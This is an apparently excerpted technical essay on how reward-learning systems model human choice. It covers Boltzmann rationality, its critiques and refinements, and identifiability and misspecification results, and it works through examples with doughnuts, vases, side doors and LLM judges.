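The robot used the same model of human behavior, Boltzmann rationality, to interpret a detour it watched, a push it felt or a written reward it read. If that model describes people badly, the robot will misread them, and more evidence may only make it more confident in the wrong reward.

### Where the formula comes from

The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce laid the groundwork in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959). He started from an axiom about odds. If a customer is three times as likely to order tea as coffee, they should still be three times as likely when the café adds juice to the menu. Luce proved that someone who obeys this axiom, and never rules an option out entirely, chooses as if each option a had a positive strength v(a):

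P(a) = v(a) / Σ v(c)

The Boltzmann model sets v(a) = exp(β · r(a)). Any positive number is the exponential of some real number, so this step alone does not restrict a single choice. The model's substantive assumption is that r, which the robot infers from how often people choose each option, also measures what they want.

Jeon and colleagues reach the same formula from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, meaning that they settle for an option that is good enough. They describe such a person as earning, on average, an amount ε less than the best available reward. Many patterns of choice fit that description, so they pick the one with the highest entropy, which assumes nothing further. To find it, maximise

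−Σ p(c) log p(c) + β · (Σ p(c) r(c) − (r_max − ε)) + λ · (Σ p(c) − 1)

where the multipliers β and λ enforce the average reward and make the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative for each p(c) to zero gives log p(c) = β · r(c) + λ − 1, so p(c) is proportional to exp(β · r(c)). The rationality parameter is therefore the value of β at which the person loses exactly ε on average, and a larger loss means a smaller β.

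Jeon and colleagues conclude that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent, but their derivation fixes only the average reward. Suppose three options are worth 0, 9 and 10. Someone who satisfices in Simon's sense, accepting anything above 8, might take the 9 and the 10 equally often and never take the 0, for an average of 9.5. A Boltzmann-rational person with the same average takes the 10 59% of the time, the 9 40% and the 0 1%. A robot that assumed the satisficer was Boltzmann-rational would conclude from the even split that the 9 and the 10 were equally good.

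### What the rationality parameter does

With two options, the probability of choosing the better one depends only on β multiplied by the gap in reward.

| β | Better option chosen, gap of 1 | Better option chosen, gap of 0.1 | Average reward lost, gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 52% | 0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 55% | 0.12 |
| 5 | 99% | 62% | 0.01 |

Much of the model's appeal is that it makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones. But doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so we can't tell from choices alone whether a person is careful with mild preferences or careless with strong ones. Researchers often set β to 1, so the scale of the inferred reward also reflects how careful the person is.

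That works only if β stays the same. People tend to take more care on an icy path than in an empty corridor, and a robot that assumes equal care will infer from sloppy walking in the corridor that the route hardly matters. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the constant with a state-dependent function β(s). This lets the model's confidence vary by state, but with any positive β the model still treats the more frequent choice as the better one.

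### The red bus and the blue bus

The economist Gérard Debreu criticized Luce's axiom in a 1960 review of the book, and later economists retold his objection as a story about buses. A commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. The bus company then paints half its buses blue. The commuter doesn't care about the colour, so they should still drive half the time. Under the axiom, however, the odds between car and red bus must stay even, and the odds between the two buses are also even. Each option therefore gets a third, which raises the buses' combined share from 50% to 67%.

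For a robot, the duplicates are usually trajectories. Suppose one possible owner always walks round the side table to protect the vase, and another is indifferent between going round and cutting across. If the robot's software lists one path each way, the indifferent owner goes round half the time, and seeing one detour moves the robot from even odds to 67% sure that the vase matters. If the software instead lists one path round and nine nearly identical paths across, the indifferent owner goes round only 10% of the time, and the same detour makes the robot 91% sure, even though the owner and the office are unchanged.

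*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) addresses the problem by letting similar trajectories affect the choice together instead of counting each one separately. In a user study, its model explained people's behaviour better than the Boltzmann model. But the model needs a measure of similarity, so someone has to decide which differences between trajectories a person would notice.

### Temptation

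Suppose Sam wants to eat less sugar and, on reflection, would choose the salad, but takes the doughnut on 80% of visits to the canteen. The Boltzmann model accounts for this with a reward gap that satisfies

1 / (1 + exp(−β · gap)) = 0.8, so gap = ln(0.8 / 0.2) / β = ln 4 / β

For any positive β, the robot concludes that Sam prefers the doughnut, by 1.39 if β is 1 and by 0.28 if β is 5.

More data makes this worse. Suppose the robot compares two candidates at β = 1, one in which Sam prefers the doughnut by ln 4 and one in which Sam prefers the salad by the same amount. Each doughnut multiplies the odds on the first candidate by 4, and each salad divides them by 4. After ten visits and eight doughnuts, the odds are 4,096 to 1. After twenty visits with the same proportion of doughnuts, they are nearly 17 million to 1. The formula assumes that lapses are independent and that Sam still chooses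 the better option more often, but Sam's lapses all go the same way.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict that person's next cigarette accurately and still be wrong about what they value, so accurate prediction is not enough to validate a model of human choice used for reward learning.

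### Adding particular biases to the model

Evans and colleagues replace the single human model with a range of possible models. Each combines a set of preferences with beliefs about the world, a level of random noise and a way of discounting the future. The algorithm uses Bayes' rule to assign a probability to each complete model, so it can attribute a bad choice to a false belief or a temptation as well as to a preference.

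Their model of temptation is hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. With k = 1 and delays in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so the person takes $100 today. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 now and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so a month ahead the same person prefers to wait for the larger sum, then changes their mind when the thirtieth day arrives.

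Each restaurant in the model has one value on arrival and another a step later. Suppose a diner starts five steps from a doughnut shop, with a vegetarian café two steps beyond it. The doughnut is worth 10 on arrival and −6 a step later, for a total of 4, while the café meal is worth 3 and then 6, for a total of 9. At the start, the discounted values are 0.81 for the doughnut and 1.04 for the café meal, so the diner sets out for the café. At the shop door, they are 7 and 2.5, so the diner goes in for the doughnut. A naive diner doesn't anticipate this change, but a sophisticated diner does and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

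In one test, the algorithm was given three trips by an agent, two ending at a doughnut shop and one reaching the café by the long way round. It put the probability that the agent preferred the café at 0.59. A version that didn't allow for time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and could explain the detour only as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% (margin of error 7 points) thought the agent preferred the café.

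That result is weaker than it sounds, since 54% is compatible with an even split. In another experiment, 120 people knew that the agent had accurate beliefs and had previously favoured the café. They gave their highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. When people lacked that background, they more often suggested a false belief, such as not knowing that a nearer doughnut shop was open, or a simple preference for one shop over the other. The algorithm also ranked these explanations above temptation. The experiments therefore show that the algorithm reasons about fictional diners much as people do, but they did not check its inferences against the motives of real diners. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than other people's guesses.

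### Habits that repeat

When the cleaning robot saw the owner take a second detour, the probability it assigned to the vase mattering rose from 0.75 to 0.90. If the owner was only repeating a habit formed on the first day, that probability should have stayed at 0.75.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, build this kind of consistency into the model. They assume that a person chooses a whole policy with probability proportional to exp(β · J), where J is the policy's expected total reward. In their example, someone walks to work by route A four days in a row although route B is better. The policy model predicts route A on the fifth day. If the reward is known, the usual model still confidently predicts route B, because it treats past choices as carrying no information about future ones.

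They tested the idea on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The usual Boltzmann model predicted players' actions no better than random guessing in any of three kitchen layouts. The policy model did nearly as well as a network trained to imitate other human players, although its only human data came from the game it was predicting, which lasted under three minutes. In a separate test, agents trained with the policy model also cooperated better with simulated human partners than agents trained with the usual one. Giving them a memory of their partner's earlier actions made little difference, which is surprising because the method is meant to adapt to habits.

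The researchers knew the reward throughout and left reward inference to later work. They argue that if the Boltzmann model can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, it will be impossible to infer the correct reward from behaviour. That goes too far, since a model can predict single actions poorly and still rank the true reward above the other candidates. But poor predictions are a good reason not to trust a high posterior probability. The policy model also still assumes that most people choose good policies, so it would not help with Sam, whose policy is always to eat the doughnut.

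### What people judge when they compare clips

When people compare two short clips, the usual formula assumes that they add up the reward earned within each one. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how good the decisions were. In a world without chance events, they define the regret of a clip as

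regret = V*(start) − (reward in the clip + V*(end))

where V*(s) is the total reward that the best policy would earn from state s. Their preference model is the Boltzmann formula with negative regret in place of summed reward.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of −1 for each step it takes until it reaches a goal, and two clips both begin six steps away. In one clip, the agent moves two steps closer, and in the other, two steps further away. Both clips earn −2, so the usual formula predicts an even split. The regret of the first is −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0, and that of the second is −6 − (−2 − 8) = 4, so the regret model predicts that people will prefer the first clip 98% of the time. In another pair of clips, one car speeds towards a wall and another avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the second car has lost any reward so far, but most viewers would think it was driven better.

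To see which formula describes people better, the researchers taught volunteers to drive a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks added or subtracted small amounts. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The regret model predicted these preferences better than summed reward did, but neither predicted individual answers well. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing, which correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the answers people actually gave.

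The difference mattered more for learning. With small sets of preferences, the regret model led to a nearly optimal policy more often than the summed-reward model, while with large sets both always did. The comparison included extra preferences that the researchers had collected only to help the summed-reward model. Without them, that model led to policies worse than moving at random.

Preferences based on summed reward also can't rule out some wrong rewards, however many preferences are collected. Adding 2 to the reward for every step in the example turns −1 into +1. Clips of equal length gain the same amount, so the predicted preferences stay the same, but an agent that earns 1 per step will avoid the goal for as long as it can. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited preferences based on regret always determine a reward with the right optimal policies, whereas preferences based on summed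 reward may not. The proof assumes that people can recognise the best decisions, which is doubtful in tasks they don't understand well. People might also judge a decision by its lucky outcome, and prefer a clip in which someone buys a winning lottery ticket to one in which they sensibly keep their money.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people judge regret but developers fit the usual formula anyway. The fitted numbers approximate the optimal advantage, meaning how much each action loses compared with the best action in that state, so they are not strictly a reward function. An agent can still do well with them in the environment where people gave their judgements, because the best action has the highest advantage in every state. But the numbers depend on where things were in that environment. If people disliked steps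 to the west because the goal lay to the east, an agent that treats their dislike as a reward will walk the wrong way if the goal moves to the west.

### Learning the biases from data

Listing biases by hand can miss some, just as listing penalties can. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to use demonstrations to learn the planner, which maps a person's reward to their behaviour. They represented the planner as a neural network that takes a gridworld and a reward and outputs a policy, so the same training process could adjust both the planner and the rewards.

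Such a network needs further information or an assumption, because behaviour alone does not separate wants from mistakes. In one version, the researchers supplied the true reward for some tasks, trained the network on those and used it to infer rewards in the others. In the other, no rewards were known, so they first trained the network to plan nearly optimally and then adjusted it to fit the demonstrations. The demonstrators were simulated people with biases such as time inconsistency and overconfidence.

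Learning the planner could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias, but the loss from replacing an exact planning algorithm with an approximate neural one was far larger than this gain. Neural networks have improved a great deal since 2019, so that loss may well be smaller now, but the need for an anchor does not depend on the size of the network.

### When mistakes reveal more than good choices

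In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied how much different biases help or hurt inference. They created irrational agents by altering the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the immediate reward plus the value of the best continuation. Treating a systematically biased agent as merely noisy made inference so much worse that a robot could do better by ignoring the behaviour and keeping its prior. But when the robot had the correct model of the bias, it could learn more from an irrational person than from a perfectly rational one.

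The naive diner shows how this can happen. A rational diner who walks straight to the café reveals only that the meal is worth more than the doughnut's total of 4. The naive diner's path gives both a lower and an upper limit on the meal's value. The diner sets out for the café, so the meal must be worth enough to be preferred from a distance, but then gives in at the shop door, so it can't be worth enough to outweigh a doughnut within reach. If the robot knows the discount rate and that two thirds of the meal's value comes afterwards, it can place the meal's total value between about 7 and 25.

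Random errors can reveal how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another. An owner who never makes a mistake walks around the table whether the vase is worth 40 or 400, so the robot cannot tell the two values apart. If the owner makes mistakes more often when less is at stake, their frequency shows how much the vase matters, provided the robot knows β, which describes how closely the owner's choices follow the reward. Mathematicians have since studied how wrong the robot's model of the owner can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading.

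### People who are still learning what they like

All these models assume that the person already knows how good each option is. But someone using a film recommender may try several genres before discovering that they like thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer from such a person's choices without seeing the rewards the person receives.

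A no-regret learner's average loss per choice, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. A Boltzmann learner picks options with probabilities proportional to exp(β · R̂), where R̂ is the person's current estimate of the rewards, which converges to their true values.

| Learner | Best option | Probabilities of a Boltzmann chooser with the true reward | Reward values |
|---|---|---|---|
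| No-regret | Guaranteed | Impossible in general | Impossible in general |
| Boltzmann | Conjectured | Conjectured | Guaranteed |

With a no-regret learner, the observer can predict that the latest choice was the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the learner faces a single repeated choice, the observer's total regret is at most 1 more than the learner's. When the choice depends on the state, the observer remembers the latest action in each state, and the difference is at most the number of states. However, the observer can't recover how much the learner values each option. Suppose someone watches nothing but thrillers from the first day. They have no regret whether they enjoy only thrillers or enjoy every genre equally. No algorithm can distinguish these two cases, so in the worst case its total error in estimating the values grows in proportion to the number of choices.

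A Boltzmann learner never stops choosing worse options some of the time, so an observer can estimate the difference in reward between two options from how often the learner chooses each one. The observer takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two frequencies and divides by β. If someone eventually watches thrillers 73% of the time and comedies 27%, and β is 1, the difference in reward is ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1. If the learner's total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, the observer's total error grows at nearly the same rate, so the average error falls towards zero. The guarantee weakens when the person rarely chooses some option, because the observer has little evidence of its value.

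The conjectures in the table concern particular rates of learning. For a single repeated choice, if every estimated reward is within e of its true value, the option predicted to be best is at most 2e worse than the true best, so part of the missing guarantee follows from the proved one. The practical difficulty is that the observer has to know β and which kind of learner it is watching. If a person settles on thrillers and stops experimenting, the observer can easily please them with another thriller, but can't learn from their later choices what to offer when the thrillers run out.

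### Limited attention

A person may also know what they want but fail to notice which option provides it. This matters particularly for language models, where a fluent response can contain an error that takes ten minutes to find. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes each comparison z by

log odds = η + β · Δ

where Δ is the gap in reward that the person would see after careful thought, β is the attention that this comparison receives, and η is a default such as a habit of picking the first response. Both β and η can differ from one comparison to the next.

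When votes split evenly between two responses, the responses may be equally good, or one may be much better in a way that few people notice. The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a small gap in quality. Xing calls the first kind of comparison "close" and the second "hidden", and argues that subtle misbehaviour by AI systems is most likely to fall among the hidden ones.

Uneven attention can produce the wrong ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. In Xing's example, A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0.

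| Pair | True gap | Attention | Log odds | Share choosing the better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% |

If each option had a single score, the log odds for A over C would be the sum of those for A over B and B over C, which is 2.4, but they are only 0.4. The Bradley-Terry model gives each option a single score, so it can't match all three log odds. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, its best fit gives about 0.98 to A, 1.11 to B and 0 to C. B gets the highest score because it beat C so clearly, and more votes would only bring the fit closer to these scores. A more flexible reward model would not solve the problem, since suitable values of β and η can make the same votes fit many different rewards.

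When raters pay less attention, it takes more comparisons to find out which of two options is better. The number grows with 1 / (β²Δ²), where β measures attention and Δ is the difference in reward between the options, so halving attention roughly quadruples the comparisons required. An extra minute on each comparison may therefore help more than an extra thousand hurried comparisons.

Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two language models. The analysis used 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. A single score per model left 4.2% of the variation in the log odds unexplained, weighted by the number of votes, whereas sampling noise alone would leave about 2.5%. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. However, the loss from using a single score was only about 0.0034 bits per comparison,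 and the result weakened when ties counted as half a win for each side. Differences in taste or in prompts could also produce the pattern, even if everyone was attentive. The votes are therefore evidence against a single score as an exact description, but not as a good approximation.

An experiment with 25 people provides better evidence that attention or skill varies. They made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle, and the slope that plays the role of β ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 between participants. Each answer carried almost no information about the size of the difference, but response times were informative, falling from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest gaps. Xing suggests that developers record how long annotators take. This should help to separate small gaps from large visible ones. It might not expose hidden gaps, because someone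 who never notices an error may approve the response quickly.

### When a language model gives the judgements

Luce was describing people, but language models now supply many of the comparisons used to train reward models. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) proposes assuming that language models' judgements contain no noise. Each answer then becomes a hard constraint on the reward weights, and a linear program finds weights that satisfy every constraint.

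Their system has a language model design measurable features for a task, makes up combinations of feature values, and has a language model choose between them based on a written description of the objective. In a simulated insulin-dosing task, one resulting reward's ranking of 500 trajectories had a correlation of 0.85 with the true reward's ranking. The correlation was 0.27 when a language model wrote the reward directly from the same description. The labels were useful there, but the experiment didn't compare noise models on them, so we don't know from it whether a noiseless model fits a language model's choices better than Bradley-Terry.

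There is some reason to doubt it. A language model can be set to give the same answer every time, which removes randomness but not error. If it reliably prefers the longer of two answers, the linear program will build that preference into the weights or, if the model's choices conflict, find no weights that satisfy them. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that the judges of the time tended to favour longer answers and answers in a particular position. Such a consistent bias resembles Sam's doughnuts more than a random slip, though newer models may show it less.

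Xing's formula, with its separate default, looks like a more promising starting point. Developers can present each pair in both orders, which cancels a constant preference for the first position, and can pad the worse answer to measure the effect of length. They can also ask the judge for the probability of each verdict, but they would have to use pairs with known differences in quality to check whether 73% means the same gap for different kinds of question. None of these checks covers mistakes in the written description that the judge works from. If a hospital's description of good insulin dosing omits the cost of treatment, even a perfectly consistent judge will leave cost out of its verdicts.

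## How much of the reward can be recovered, and how wrong the human model may be

Even with a perfect human model and unlimited data, a robot can't recover the whole reward from behaviour. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out exactly what remains unknown. They assume the robot has watched a person long enough to know the probability of every action in every state, and ask which rewards would have produced those probabilities.

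Their version of the Boltzmann model describes one action at a time:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. A reward that arrives t steps later is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1. The reward R(s, a, s′) can depend on the state, the action and the state that follows.

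### Two changes that behaviour cannot reveal

The first change is potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state and set

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For example, an owner can walk from the desk to the kitchen directly or through a corridor. Suppose Φ is 10 in the corridor and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. Shaping then adds 9 to the reward for entering the corridor and subtracts 10 from the reward for leaving it. The subtraction comes one step later, so from the desk it is discounted to 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the two cancel. In general, shaping lowers Q(s, a) by Φ(s) for every action in state s. The Boltzmann formula depends only on the differences between these Q-values, so the owner's behaviour stays the same.

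Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999 as a way for reward designers to give a learning agent hints without changing which policies are best.

The second change is redistribution over next states, which alters the rewards for the possible results of an action but preserves their average. Suppose the owner sometimes tries a side door that is open half the time. Three candidate rewards give this action the same expected value:

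| Candidate | Door open | Door locked | Expected value at even odds | Expected value if open 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | −10 | 0 | 8 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −10 | +10 | 0 | −8 |

An owner with any of these rewards would try the door equally often. Redistribution can also assign any reward to a result that never happens, because its probability is zero.

Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards lead to the same Boltzmann behaviour exactly when they differ by potential shaping, redistribution or a combination of the two. This assumes the robot knows β. If it doesn't, the robot can't recover the reward's scale either.

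In the environment where the person acted, shaping changes the expected total reward of every policy by the same amount, and redistribution doesn't change it at all. Every reward that fits the behaviour therefore ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, so a robot that optimises any of them there will do what the person wants.

Perfect behaviour reveals less about the reward. If the owner always acts optimally, and the robot knows every action the owner considers optimal, the robot can find the best policies but usually can't rank the others. It would need that ranking if its arm were too short to carry out the best policy. If the owner also habitually uses only one of several equally good actions, the robot can't tell whether an unused action is just as good or much worse.

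### Why the reward may fail in a new environment

A robot that learned about the side door when it was open half the time might move to a building where the door is open 90% of the time. Trying the door there is worth 8 under candidate A, 0 under B and −8 under C. If another route is worth 4, the robot should try the door under A and take the other route under B or C, but it can't tell which candidate is right from anything it saw in the first building.

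Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with a slippery floor, where a step to the right lands straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right with equal probability, and steps in other directions slip in the same way. One reward function might give 1 for landing in any of the three cells to the right. Another might give −1 for straight right and 2 for each diagonal, so a step to the right still earns 1 on average. If both use the opposite signs for cells to the left, every action has the same expected reward under both functions on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where each step lands as intended, the robot should go right under the first function and left under the second.

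Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem. In the corridor example, an agent with γ = 0.8 would still earn the extra 9 on entering, but the later penalty of 10 would count as 8, so the corridor gains 1 over the direct route. With Φ set to 1,000, it gains 100, and the robot goes through the corridor for a bonus that the owner's behaviour gave no evidence for.

The transfer theorems generalise these examples. If redistributing the reward does not change a person's behaviour, no amount of data on that behaviour can guarantee learning a reward with the right optimal policies once the dynamics change. If potential shaping does not change the behaviour, the same is true once the discount factor changes, provided that actions affect what happens next. Both theorems apply to optimal and Boltzmann behaviour.

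The theorems hold however small the change to the environment is. With probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, payoffs of +10 and −10 have an expected value of only 0.2, but payoffs of +1,000 and −1,000 have an expected value of 20, and the original behaviour fits both pairs. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Whatever the true reward is, some pairs of rewards that fit the behaviour are as far apart as this scale allows in the new environment, so at least one reward in each of these pairs must be about 0.5 or more from the true one.

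These are worst cases, and they depend on candidate rewards with huge payoffs that happen to cancel in training. A robot could favour simpler rewards, but that preference gives a guarantee only if the true reward is also known to be simple.

A natural restriction is to let the reward depend only on the state and the action. This rules out redistribution on its own, but Skalse and Abate point out that a combination of shaping and redistribution can still satisfy it. For example, with γ = 0.9, the reward might add 4.5 for trying the side door, whether or not it opens, and subtract 10 for leaving the room behind it. If the door opens half the time, the two changes cancel in expectation, since 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 4.5. If it opens 90% of the time, their expected total is 4.5 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = −3.6, which wrongly discourages the robot from trying the door.

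### Which mistakes in the human model are harmless

So far we have assumed that the robot's model of the human is correct. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) defines when a wrong model is good enough. The person behaves according to one model, but the robot assumes another and finds a reward that explains the behaviour under that assumption. The assumed model is good enough if every reward found this way is equivalent to the true one. Two rewards can count as equivalent if they have the same best policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies the same way.

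A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers the difference in value between two actions by dividing the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies by β. If the person's β is 2 and the robot assumes 1, every inferred difference is twice as large as it should be, but the rankings stay the same. The robot also assigns the highest value to the action the person takes most often, so it finds the best policies whenever the likeliest action is the best one, even if the other probabilities are far from what the Boltzmann model predicts.

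| Model the robot assumes | Mistakes that preserve the ranking of all policies | Mistakes that preserve the best policies |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | Only a wrong β | Any behaviour in which the best action is the likeliest and every action has some chance |
| Optimality | None | None |

The theorems show that these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. The robot can tolerate an error in β that varies from one true reward to another, but not one that varies from state to state if it needs the full ranking. Suppose the same amount is at stake on an icy path and in a corridor, but the owner chooses the better action 99% of the time on the ice and 60% of the time in the corridor. A robot that assumes β = 1 infers that the better action is worth 4.6 more than the alternative on the ice, but only 0.41 more in the corridor. It still chooses the right action in each place,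 but if it could do only one of them well, it would give the ice about eleven times as much weight as the corridor, when the two should count equally.

Sam, who wants to eat salad but usually takes the doughnut, fails even the more generous condition, because the likeliest action is the wrong one. Someone without this weakness can fail it too. Suppose one road leads to a single route worth 2 and another leads to ten routes worth 1 each. Under the Boltzmann model of whole routes with β = 1, the person takes the second road 79% of the time, because it has more routes. A robot that instead assumes a Boltzmann choice at each junction, another standard model, wrongly concludes that the second road is better.

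The optimality model makes no allowance for mistakes. It assumes that every action a person takes is one of the best available, so even a single mistake counts as evidence that the action was a good one.

Skalse and Abate also show that none of the standard models is robust to even a small error in the assumed dynamics or discount factor behind the person's behaviour. However small the error, the reward the robot learns can be at a distance of about 0.5 from the true one. This is worrying for the discount factor, because researchers often choose it for convenience and it is hard to infer from a person's behaviour. People may not use a fixed one, as with the diner whose plans changed at the door of the doughnut shop. Like the transfer theorems, however, this result relies on allowing a wide range of candidate rewards.

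### When a small change in behaviour reverses the reward

A robot can only estimate a person's action probabilities, and Skalse and Abate prove that a small error in them can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. In any human model where behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, two rewards that rank policies in opposite orders can produce arbitrarily similar behaviour.

The reason is easiest to see when a person is nearly indifferent between two options. If option A is worth 0.004 more to them than option B and β = 1, they pick A 50.1% of the time. If B is worth 0.004 more, they pick A 49.9% of the time. A robot would have to watch about a million choices to be reasonably sure which option the person prefers, and a tiny error in its human model could lead it to infer the wrong preference.

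Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof shows a problem only for rewards very close to zero, which may be unlikely in practice. They show that considering only rewards above some minimum size doesn't remove the problem. The person's choices depend on the difference between the rewards, so with rewards of 1,000.002 for A and 999.998 for B, the person still picks A 50.1% of the time. If the two rewards must differ by at least 1, the person picks A either at least 73% of the time or at most 27%, and a small error can't turn one case into the other.

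This makes the theorem less damaging than it appears. Someone who is almost indifferent between two options loses almost nothing when the robot picks the wrong one. Skalse and Abate's distance ignores the reward's overall scale, so it counts this mistake as heavily as reversing a strong preference.

### Experiments with wrong models

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) were more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They too proved that small biases, if chosen to do the most harm, can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But they found conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model. The main condition is that the probability of the observed behaviour, as a function of the reward, has a single well-defined peak, so that a small change in the behaviour moves the peak only slightly.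 Their experiments on discrete and continuous control tasks, with simulated and human data, supported the theory.

Skalse and Abate object that a single best-fitting reward rarely exists and that Hong and colleagues don't establish when their condition holds. They also object to measuring error by the straight-line distance between rewards. By that measure, a reward can be far from its double, which ranks every policy the same way, and a tiny reward is close to its negative, which ranks policies in the opposite order. These objections limit the guarantee, but a better human model still usually leads to a better reward, as Chan and colleagues also found with simulated irrational agents.

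An error about what the person could have done is harder to keep small. In Freedman, Shah and Dragan's experiments on wrong choice sets, some errors neither helped nor hurt on average, while others led the robot to infer the opposite of the truth. The robustness theorems help explain the second kind. If the robot overlooks the chair that blocks the shortcut, the best action on its list may be one the owner never takes. The owner's behaviour is then about as far as it can be from making the best action the most likely one.

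The true reward may also be missing from the robot's candidates. Suppose a robot arm has a feature for height but none for its distance to a laptop. Its owner pushes it away from the laptop, and the pushes happen to move the arm up 60% of the time and down 40%. The arm's two candidate rewards are a preference for high paths and a preference for low ones, each with a reward gap of 1 between high and low. With β = 1, the odds on "high" climb as the odds on the doughnut did for Sam, reaching 7 to 1 after 10 pushes and nearly 500 million to 1 after 100, although the owner has no preference about height.

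Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, point out that tracking uncertainty doesn't solve this problem, because Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with each other and doesn't test whether any of them is good. Their robot also estimates how well its best candidate explains what the person did, treats a poor fit as a low β, and learns less from it. They tested the method on a seven-jointed arm with both demonstrations and physical corrections.

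In the laptop example, the β that best fits the pushes is 0.41. Using it reduces the odds after 100 pushes to about 3,300 to 1, so the arm still becomes confident, but more slowly. The method works best when the missing feature is unrelated to the ones the robot has. A low β also doesn't identify its cause, since it can come from a careless person or from one with a concern that the robot's features leave out.

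This problem is in tension with the transfer theorems. Allowing only a few candidates makes the reward easier to identify and more likely to carry over to new environments, but also makes the true reward more likely to be left out. That risk disappears if every possible reward is allowed, but then the candidates with huge rewards that cancel out in training return.

### Evidence from several environments

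The main way to address the transfer theorems is to observe people in more than one environment. For example, suppose the payoff is x for an open door and y for a locked one. Behaviour at even odds shows that 0.5x + 0.5y = 0, and behaviour in a building where the door is open 90% of the time shows that 0.9x + 0.1y = 8. The only solution is x = 10 and y = −10. In *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed more generally that combining environments can reduce the ambiguity.

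The environments have to differ enough for x to be estimated precisely. If the second building's door were open 51% of the time, its expected value would be 0.2, and an error of up to 0.1 in estimating that value would leave x anywhere between 5 and 15. In the building with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the same error leaves x between about 9.9 and 10.1.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, study which environments to choose when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The robot learns about the weights from differences between trajectories, so it can't separate features that always change together, such as messes removed and bleach used. Feedback from an office where some messes come off with water would help separate these two. Larian and colleagues prove that whenever a second environment offers a kind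 of difference that the first lacks, it can remove some ambiguity that would remain even after unlimited feedback in the first.

The layout of an environment can by itself affect how much of the reward can be recovered. In one pair of small grids with the same two features, every reward that fit all the optimal behaviour in the first grid also fit all the optimal behaviour in the second, but some rewards that fit the second did not fit the first. A robot taught only in the second grid could therefore fail in the first.

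Larian and colleagues turned this into a teaching method. Each piece of feedback provides constraints that rule out some weights. The method first lists all the constraints that feedback in the training environments could provide. It then repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most uncovered constraints, until the list is covered. Finally, it picks individual pieces of feedback within those environments in the same way.

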